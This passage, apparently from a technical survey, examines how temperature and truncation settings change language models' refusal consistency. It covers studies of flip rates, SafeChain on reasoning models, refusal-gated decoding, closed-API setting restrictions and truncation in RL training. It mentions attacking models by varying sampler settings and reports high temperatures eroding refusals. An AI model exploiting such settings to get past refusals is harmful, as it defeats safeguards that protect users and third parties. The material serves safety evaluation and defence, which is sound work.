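*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on plain sampling because its tests switched off top-p and top-k. Four models answered 876 harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label differed between seeds at the same temperature.

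| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, but full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful. This is plausible for Llama-3.1, which La Rosa found to lose accuracy at T = 1. However, a shift from full to partial compliance could produce the same result.

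The greedy row should be zero but isn't, because rounding on graphics processors can depend on which requests the hardware handles together, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 gave identical text for all five seeds on only 17.6% of requests. The judge was also inconsistent, and on 9 of those 154 requests it gave different labels to the identical answers. A flip rate of 20% therefore does not mean that one request in five switched between refusing and complying. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the share of requests that flipped anywhere across the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

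These results can be compared only loosely with those of Howard and colleagues, although two of the models are the same. The studies used different requests, judges and answer lengths, and Larsen counted changes in either direction and shifts to partial compliance. At T = 1, Qwen2.5 changed its label on 22.8% of requests under plain sampling, and with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 it gave a coherent non-refusal on 17.2% of refused requests. For Llama-3.1, the figures were much further apart, at 23.6% under plain sampling and 3.2% with p-less. The direction of the difference makes sense, because a strict cutoff that mostly leaves one token should make a model's refusals more consistent at T = 1. That is a reason to run the missing experiment, which this comparison can't replace.

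Other work at ordinary temperatures also found that temperature affects consistency more than the average rate of harmful compliance. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine instruction-tuned models at six temperatures from 0 to 1, combined with three levels of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Six judge models assessed about 322,000 answers. For the more vulnerable models, a higher temperature sharply increased decision instability, which reached 53.0% at T = 1, even where the average rate of harmful compliance changed modestly.

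Prasad and Pal tested whether quantization and temperature amplify each other. They mostly did not, at least up to T = 1, so compressed models were not generally more sensitive to temperature. The study's index of combined damage, which is positive when the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Quantization to 4 bits left harmful compliance unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

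A higher temperature can also raise the average harmfulness score in some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 on models that developers had trained further for other purposes. The models built on Llama always had a higher average score at T = 0.7, while those built on Mistral showed no discernible effect.

### Reasoning models

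A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so sampling can change the outcome at many more points. The model can also write something harmful in its reasoning and still refuse in its answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such models, released in late 2024 and early 2025, and judged the reasoning together with the answer.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing truncation directly. The team varied temperature, p and k in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Safety fell as temperature rose, but p and k had no significant effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests for which all five answers were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

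The finding on p and k fits the account that suppressed behaviours rank high enough to survive any ordinary cut. It would also follow if the team varied p and k near these models' recommended temperature of 0.6, where the tail holds very little probability and there is hardly anything to remove. The finding can't be extended to T = 1.5 or 2, where the same cut removes much more.

The drop from 30% to under 20% also calls for caution. The team's other repeated sampling used sets of 60 and 50 requests, where ten points is only five or six requests. Requiring five safe answers out of five also makes a model look worse as its answers become more varied, even if each answer is as likely to be safe as before. At T = 0 the five answers are practically identical, so one safe answer in effect counts five times.

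In *SafeChain*, the twelve models gave safe answers 62.5% of the time on average at their developers' recommended settings. The requests came from StrongReject, a benchmark of requests that violate usage policies. Under greedy decoding, on a larger set from the same benchmark, the figure was 59.7%. Moderate sampling with truncation therefore did not visibly lower the average. But the models gave five safe answers out of five to only 41.3% of the requests, so how safe they appear depends on which measure a developer reads.

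(The team also checked automatic judges against human labels. Searching for refusal phrases agreed with people on 70.2% of answers, and the safety classifier Llama-Guard on 88.2%. This is further reason to distrust phrase matching at high temperatures, where refusals lose their usual wording.)

### Settling the refusal before sampling

If truncation can't separate a harmful opening from a merely unusual one, a developer can make the decision to refuse before the sampler does anything. Howard and colleagues propose a method of this kind, refusal-gated decoding. It works as follows:

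1. The model starts to answer greedily, as a probe that the user doesn't see.
2. After each token, a program compares the text with a list of refusal openings for that model. The text passes if it could still grow into one of them, as "I" could grow into "I cannot", or if it already begins with one.
3. If the text fails, the program discards the probe and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
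4. If it keeps passing until the answer ends or reaches the length limit, the user gets the greedy refusal.

Most answers fail the check within a few tokens, so the probe takes little compute. The server also reuses the prompt's computations when it starts the new answer. The program discards the probe so that the new answer has exactly the same distribution as under ordinary high-temperature sampling. If it kept the greedy tokens, every answer would begin with the model's most predictable words, and the user would lose some of the variety they raised the temperature to get.

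At T = 2, the method raised mean refusal preservation from 91.9% to 98.3%. It also reduced the share of refused requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, from 14.50–38.17% to 1.52–11.92%, depending on the model. Generating a complete greedy answer first preserves refusals equally well but nearly doubles the waiting time. The next table compares the methods' drawbacks. Its last column shows the percentage of JailbreakBench requests answered under greedy decoding that each method still sampled at the high temperature.

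| Method | Added waiting time | Answered requests still sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Complete greedy answer first | 93–99% | 98–100% |
| LlamaGuard-4, a classifier that screens the prompt | 4.5–18.7% | 86–94% |
| Shieldstral, a smaller prompt classifier | 1.1–3.1% | 47–60% |
| TPC, a probe of the model's activations | 0.6–1.8% | 23–39% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 2.2–4.3% | 98–100% |
| Refusal-gated decoding with an activation classifier | 0–0.5% | 98–100% |

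Shieldstral and TPC preserved about as many refusals, but they judge whether a *prompt* looks harmful, and many of the harmless JailbreakBench requests resemble harmful ones. Users who sent those requests would get a greedy answer and none of the variety. The last row uses a classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether it will refuse, and skips the probe when the prediction is confident. (For six of the seven models the team computed the activations in advance, so its timing leaves out some of the work. On Llama-3.1, where the timing included everything, the added wait was 0.2%.)

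The team also tried SafeDecoding, an older method that steers the first two tokens towards those preferred by a second model with extra safety training. On Llama-3.1 it preserved refusals about as well as refusal-gated decoding and refused more of the harmful requests. But it answered only 33.9% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, against 86.4% for refusal-gated decoding. Steering two tokens was enough to make the model refuse most harmless requests, as one would expect if the opening of an answer largely decides the rest.

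Refusal-gated decoding misses refusals whose openings aren't on its list. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama's. Most of these began by changing the subject, objecting to the premise or refusing in words that weren't on the list. A few offered help and then declined, but adding "I can help" to the list would also flag many ordinary answers. When the program misses a refusal, the ordinary sampler writes the response and often refuses anyway, so Qwen2.5 lost only 4.3% of its refusals overall.

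A more basic limit is that the method only reproduces the decisions the model makes under greedy decoding. It adds no protection where the model complies with a harmful request under greedy decoding. It also restores refusals of harmless requests, which lowered the rate of coherent answers to those requests by between 0.24 and 8.10 points compared with ordinary sampling at T = 2. Because it checks only for refusals, it does nothing about an answer that the model would have given anyway but that turns harmful partway through, or about rudeness, flattery and other habits that have no recognisable opening.

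### Recited text, bias and toxic language

Developers also train models not to recite copyrighted text, repeat stereotypes or use abusive language. None of the refusal studies above measured how often models do these things under different samplers. Refusals may be a poor guide to these behaviours, because the arithmetic suggests that truncation and temperature have opposite effects on some of them.

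The closest measurement comes from Larsen, who sorted the harmful requests into categories by keyword and found that answers to requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable. For 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The average rate of full compliance on the copyright requests was 45.9%. This rate measures whether a model agreed to supply the text, but a model that agreed could still write something that only resembled the original.

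To recite a memorised passage, a model must draw the correct token at every step. Suppose the passage is 100 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.97, with the other 0.03 spread over 300 tail tokens. Plain sampling at T = 1 recites the whole passage about 5% of the time, once it has started. Top-p 0.95 leaves only the correct token at each step, so the model always finishes the passage. Plain sampling at T = 1.5 lowers the probability of each correct token to 0.60, and the model practically never finishes. Adding min-p 0.05 at that temperature removes the tail, so the model again finishes every time. A real passage would have some less certain steps, which would lower all of these figures, but truncation at T = 1 would still make complete recitation more likely as long as it kept the correct tokens.

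Bias can work in the same direction when a model favours one likely word over another. If a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" at probability 0.92 and "he" at 0.08, top-p 0.9 produces "she" every time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 instead produces "he" 16% of the time, if those are the only two options. A stricter cut makes the majority answer more dominant, but a flatter distribution is not automatically fairer, and neither method necessarily matches the real proportion of men in nursing.

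Whether truncation removes abusive language depends on the prompt. The same insult may be deep in the tail after a polite prompt, where truncation removes it, but among the most likely next words after a hostile one. A test would have to include both kinds of prompt and report them separately, since an average could hide an effect in each.

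## How settings are chosen for aligned models

Most people use the settings a model's maker recommends or the defaults of the program that runs it, and few sample at T = 2. La Rosa puts typical default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

### Settings that come with open-weight models

The table lists settings for several open-weight models, with llama.cpp's defaults for comparison. A dash means the source gives no value. La Rosa checked the temperatures for Llama, Mistral and llama.cpp in July 2026. Howard and colleagues used the cuts listed for Qwen and Gemma. For DeepSeek-V3.2, NVIDIA and SGLang's guide to running the model on its engine, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, give the same two values.

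| Model or program | T | Top-p | Top-k | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 0.9 | off | off |
| Mistral instruct models | 0.15 | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | — | — |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B | — | 0.8 | 20 | — |
| Qwen3.8-27B | — | 0.95 | 20 | — |
| Gemma 4 | — | 0.95 | 64 | — |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 |

These settings give quite different results at the step where token A has a probability of 0.90, B has 0.06 and 400 tail tokens share 0.04. Llama's settings always produce A, because A alone reaches the top-p threshold of 0.9. DeepSeek's produce B 6.25% of the time, and llama.cpp's 3.3%. Mistral's temperature of 0.15 gives B a chance of about one in 70 million.

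The cuts differ even more once a user raises the temperature. The next table gives the chance of drawing a tail token under each cut at the same step, with temperature applied first, then top-k, then top-p on the rescaled probabilities.

| Cut | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 (Qwen3.8) | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 (Gemma 4) | 0 | 6% | 31% |
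| Top-p 0.9 (Llama 3.1) | 0 | 38% | 75% |
| Top-p 0.95 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 0 | 41% | 76% |

At T = 1, every truncation setting in the table removes the whole tail. At T = 1.5, the two settings without top-k keep most of it. A recommended top-p is therefore incomplete without the temperature it was chosen for. Raising the temperature of Llama or DeepSeek well above 1 calls for adding a stricter cut or using an engine that truncates before applying temperature.

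A cut can also apply by default, as three do in llama.cpp. Llama's weights come with a configuration file that includes the recommended temperature. A server that loads such a file may apply any top-p or top-k in it to requests that set only the temperature. A team that believes it is measuring plain sampling may therefore be measuring a much narrower distribution.

Requesting a short answer at T = 5 can reveal a hidden cutoff. If the top token is ten billion times as probable as each of 100,000 others at T = 1, that ratio falls to 100 at T = 5. The top token then has a probability of only about 0.1%, so the answer should be noise from the first word. If the answer is readable, either a cutoff is active or the server did not apply the temperature.

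### What closed services allow

Companies that serve their models only through an API, an interface for other programs, decide which settings customers can change. Anthropic has reduced customers' choice in several steps. According to its *Release Notes* (2025), it lowered the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software.

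The effect of this small change adds up over a long output. If the two cuts keep exactly 99.9% and 99% of the probability at every step, a 1,000-token output under the old default contains about nine tokens that the new default would exclude. Even one of those could break a tool call, which has to follow an exact format.

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, accepts a temperature or a top-p setting but not both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the same restriction, and Anthropic warns that requests to them will fail if they include both settings. Users of these models therefore can't lower top-p to keep text readable at a higher temperature, which is the usual method.

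Anthropic stopped letting users change temperature, top-p and top-k, starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that any non-default value for these settings causes an error on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can cause one on Haiku 5.5, released in October. In August 2026, Anthropic also dropped all three settings from the main request methods of its Python library. The entries announcing these changes give no reason for them.

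Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes "effort" as the control for how deeply the model thinks, how long it takes and what it costs. Effort changes how much the model reasons before answering but doesn't directly flatten or sharpen the next-token probabilities, so it can't replace temperature. A customer who wants more varied answers from such a model has to change the prompt, such as by asking for several answers in one reply, as in verbalized sampling.

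Fixing the sampling settings also appears to make watermarking more reliable. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the company's watermark when a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Any claim that Anthropic removed these settings for this reason would be a guess.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models seem to have a similar restriction. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error message that the model does not support the temperature setting. One user adds that requests succeed if temperature and top-p are set to their default value of 1. A user who objected to the restriction wanted less randomness, because many applications depend on consistent answers. The thread's explanations of OpenAI's motives are customers' guesses.

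An intermediary can hide a restriction from its customers. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, accepts all three settings for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores them without warning. An experimenter who compared T = 0.2 with T = 1 through OpenRouter would get both sets of answers at the same settings, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model. Sending one prompt ten times at T = 0 would expose the problem. Rounding can make greedy answers diverge slightly, but they shouldn't begin in ten different ways.

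Restricting sampler settings also affects safety. Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2 by trying different sampler settings, which a customer can't do on a service that fixes them. Outside researchers also can't test how a model on such a service would behave at T = 1.5, which is one reason the evidence on refusals at high temperature comes from open-weight models. Customers can still sample repeatedly at the default settings, which can expose any refusal that fails only occasionally.

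### Truncation during reinforcement learning

Developers also have to choose sampler settings while they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of answers, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Cutting off low-probability tokens can keep long training answers coherent, which was the purpose of Dia's variant of top-nσ. But the usual update assumes that the answers came from the same distribution that the trainer is updating, which isn't true when the sampler truncates that distribution.

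At the A/B step, top-p 0.95 draws A with probability 0.9375 and B with 0.0625, while the model's own probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06. When the trainer reinforces a drawn token $a$, it follows the derivative of $\log p_a$ with respect to each logit. That derivative is $1 - p_a$ for the drawn token and $-p_i$ for every other token $i$. Averaged over the sampler's draws, the push on the logit of token $i$ is proportional to

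$$q_i - p_i$$

where $q_i$ is the token's probability after the cut.

Suppose answers that pass through this step score above average by the same amount whether they continue with A or B. The choice made no difference to the score, so the trainer should leave these probabilities alone. Instead, it pushes A up by 0.0375 and B up by 0.0025, and pushes the tail tokens down by 0.04 in total (in units that depend on the score and the learning rate). If the answers score below average, these changes reverse, and the trainer makes the tail tokens more likely even though the sampler never tried any of them.

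The remedy is to use the truncated distribution in the update too. The average push then becomes $q_i - q_i = 0$. Likewise, a trainer that samples at T = 0.8 has to calculate its probabilities at T = 0.8.

Trainers also often use one batch of answers for several updates. After the first update, the model's probabilities no longer match those that produced the batch, so trainers correct for the difference using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With truncation, the new model might also keep a different set of tokens. If A rose to 0.96, for example, top-p 0.95 would now exclude B. The ratio for B would then be zero, and the cases where the old model drew B would contribute nothing to the update.

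DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, dealt with this by saving the kept set from the original sampling. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical commentary on the model, describes the method, called "Keep Sampling Mask", as preserving the top-p or top-k cut so that the old and new models choose from the same tokens. If $S$ is the saved set and $Z(S)$ the total probability that a model gives it, the ratio for token $a$ is

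$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)/Z_{\text{new}}(S)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)/Z_{\text{old}}(S)}$$

Suppose an update changes A from 0.90 to 0.85, B from 0.06 to 0.05 and the tail from 0.04 to 0.10. Without the mask, A's ratio is 0.85/0.90 = 0.944, which suggests A has become less likely. With the mask, A's share of the saved set rises from 0.9375 to 0.9444, a ratio of 1.007, so A has become slightly more likely among the tokens the sampler could have picked.

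*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes NLPO, a method that limits which tokens the model can choose during training. NLPO keeps a second copy of the model, updated only once every set number of steps, and uses it to learn which tokens to mask. It restricts the model to a top-p set and divides the kept probabilities by their total, as an ordinary top-p sampler does.

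Truncation in training gives users a reason to consider the maker's settings carefully. With a saved mask, the reward never acts directly on the logits of discarded tokens, although these logits still shift because all tokens share the same network weights. If a user switches truncation off in a model trained this way, the sampler can draw tokens that training neither rewarded nor penalised at that point. This may matter more for models that write at length, because each extra token is another chance to draw one of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developer's own report, acknowledges that the model usually needs more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to reach the same quality.

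### A procedure for tuning

The recommended settings suit the tasks the model's developer had in mind, which may not include writing ten different openings for a story. Users can change these settings in an order that makes each result easy to interpret.

The model maker's settings are the baseline. Before changing them, it helps to record the engine, the order of its samplers, every truncation setting and penalty, the length limit and whether thinking is on. La Rosa cites evidence that benchmark scores vary with the engine even under greedy decoding, so a difference between results from two engines may be due to the engines themselves. A large drop can still appear in both. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 38 points on grade-school mathematics in llama.cpp, and 40 points when La Rosa ran the official weights through Hugging Face's Transformers library.

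The next run should use T = 1 with truncation turned off. Truncating at T = 1 can't increase variety at any single step, and this is approximately true for whole answers, so the run gives a rough estimate of how much variety a user could gain by loosening truncation. If ten answers contain three different ideas at the maker's settings and still only three without truncation, the user can stop adjusting top-p. Some of the text may be broken without truncation, so the count should include only usable answers.

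If the ceiling is too low, users can raise the temperature in steps of 0.1 or 0.2 while keeping the cutoff fixed. Small steps help because the collapse can be sudden. For example, raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B directly from 1 to 1.5 would have missed a usable range around 1.3.

The cheapest warning sign is the share of answers that hit the length limit or lack the requested format. A program can count these without knowing the right answers, so the check works on a service's own prompts. La Rosa used a rule of this kind to decide which models needed a full comparison of samplers. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 under plain sampling, a model qualified if any of these happened on either benchmark:

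- accuracy fell by at least 15 points
- the share of answers that hit the length limit rose by at least 20 points
- the share that stated the answer in the requested form fell by at least 20 points

La Rosa set these thresholds before running the four models they applied to, and three of the four qualified. The test used 1,000 answers per model. The unlabelled part alone needs far fewer, since about 60 answers at each temperature are usually enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. Services often care about smaller changes, though, and detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes nearly 800 answers at each temperature.

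The change in this share is what matters, because a long-winded model can reach the limit often and still be coherent. The format also has to be one that incoherent text won't match by accident. On the mathematics benchmark, La Rosa's program used the last number in the text when it couldn't find a proper final answer. Incoherent text usually contains a number, so the program recorded the model's breakdowns as wrong answers.

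The next step is to test refusals at the settings that passed the earlier checks and, for comparison, at the maker's settings. Each prompt needs several samples. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a coherent non-refusal, even ten samples will include none about 60% of the time. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work finding that attacks succeed more often as the number of attempts grows. They infer that when a system draws many samples, the relevant risk is that at least one is not a refusal.

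Sampling more responses to each prompt doesn't replace testing more prompts, because losses tend to be concentrated on a minority of requests. Even if a model refuses 300 different harmful requests once each, its average failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The test set also needs harmless requests. Otherwise, a setting that makes a model refuse more of everything will look safe.

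Only one setting should change at a time. Suppose a tester raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5 and lowers top-p from 0.95 to 0.8 in the same run, expecting the changes to offset each other. At the A/B step, if temperature is applied before top-p, the sampler goes from keeping no tail tokens to keeping 220. If the text gets worse, the tester may well blame the lower top-p, which on its own would have left only A.

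Tuning one setting at a time can miss a good combination. If temperature is applied before truncation, the best top-p at T = 1 is unlikely to be the best at T = 1.5, so top-p needs to be checked again after the temperature is chosen. The problem is smaller with top-k or top-nσ, or in an engine that truncates before applying temperature.

The last step is to compare the chosen settings with the model maker's. Khanbayov and Kurban's estimates imply that it would take thousands of prompts to confirm a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy. If the new settings show no clear gain in whatever the user wanted, it is sensible to return to the maker's settings, which other people have at least tested.

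### Choosing a cut by diversity and risk

The procedure starts with a fixed cut but doesn't specify how to choose it. Most papers choose it by comparing finished texts. In *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2025) object that the results of such comparisons depend heavily on hand-picked parameters and a limited set of example texts. They propose judging the cut itself, at each step, by how much diversity and risk it allows.

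For this they use a prefix tree, which stores many sentences and merges those that begin the same way. Each branching point holds all the words of a sentence up to that point, along with the words that followed them in the collected text. The tree shows several possible continuations of the same beginning, which a single reference text can't.

As a simplified example, suppose the tree contains "late", "full" and "empty" as continuations of "The train was", and a model ranks these words 1st, 2nd and 12th. Zhou and colleagues may define their measures differently. Top-k with k = 2 keeps only two of the three recorded words. With k = 12 it keeps all three, plus nine words that nobody in the collection used there. The recorded words kept represent diversity, and the unrecorded ones represent risk. Averaging both over thousands of branching points shows how much diversity and risk each value of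 k brings. The same calculation for top-p or min-p lets a user compare how much diversity each rule allows at an acceptable level of risk.

Zhou and colleagues present their comparison as a practical guide for choosing parameters. It avoids a problem in the dispute over min-p, where the outcome depended on which settings of each sampler the experimenters compared. It also separates the cutoff from temperature, so a user can choose the cutoff first and then raise the temperature with some idea of which tokens it will affect.

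The approach has limits that matter for aligned models. A finite collection never contains every good continuation, so some of the "risky" words will be acceptable. In the toy case, "delayed" might be one of the nine. This inflates the measured risk of permissive cuts, most of all in open-ended writing. Preference training also moves a model away from ordinary text, and a good opening for an assistant's reply may be rare in a collection of ordinary sentences. A word that begins a harmful answer can also be a normal continuation in human writing. A low risk score therefore means only that the text is likely to make sense, and the refusal tests are still necessary.

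### A story-writing service

A hypothetical company offers story openings of about 400 tokens, generated by Gemma-4-12B on vLLM at T = 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. It shows each user three openings to choose from, and users complain that the three are nearly the same story.

The company collects 40 typical requests and draws ten openings for each at every setting, for a total of 400 per setting. A language model labels the premise of each opening, and staff check a sample of the labels. A program can't check a story for a final answer, so the prompt asks the model to start with a title and end with a fixed closing line. An opening counts as unfinished if it lacks the title or the closing line, or if it runs to 800 tokens. The results in the table are invented.

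| Setting | Different premises in ten openings | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 2.8 | 1% |
| T = 1, no cut | 3.0 | 2% |
| T = 1.2, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 3.2 | 2% |
| T = 1.5, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 3.6 | 11% |
| T = 1.5, min-p 0.1 | 3.5 | 2% |

Removing the cut barely increases variety over the baseline, so there is little reason to loosen top-p. Raising the temperature helps somewhat, but at T = 1.5 one opening in nine doesn't finish properly, probably because of tail tokens. By the earlier arithmetic, a step like the A/B one produces a tail token 6% of the time at T = 1.5 with Gemma's cut, while min-p 0.1 removes the tail there entirely. Switching to min-p 0.1 at the same temperature confirms this explanation, since the share of unfinished openings drops back to 2% and most of the added variety remains.

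Even the best setting adds less than one distinct premise per ten openings, so the company tries a different prompt, still at T = 1 with the original cut. It asks for ten one-line premises in a single reply, picks three at random and requests an opening for each in a separate call. Suppose the ten premises include seven distinct ones. The new prompt has then added about four premises, compared with less than one from the higher temperature, so the company keeps the maker's sampler settings for the prose.

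The company can still raise the temperature for the list of premises alone. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being a stray, a 30-token premise has an 86% chance of containing none, compared with 13% for a 400-token opening. The company can also easily discard a garbled premise before generating a full story from it.

The refusal test has to cover the whole chain, because the second request contains text that the model wrote in response to the first. The harmful requests should be worded as the service's users would word them, such as a request for a story in which a chemist explains a dangerous procedure step by step. Howard and colleagues used plain requests, and their results may not apply to fiction. For each request, the company runs the chain several times and counts how often at least one of the three openings contains harmful detail, since the user sees all of them.

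If the higher temperature for premises makes the model lose too many refusals, the company can return to T = 1 for that stage or add refusal-gated decoding, which keeps the model's greedy refusals and samples everything else as before. The company would need to repeat the tests if it moved to a smaller model, even one in the same family. With the same truncation settings at T = 2, Gemma-4-E4B lost a much larger share of its refusals than Gemma-4-12B did.
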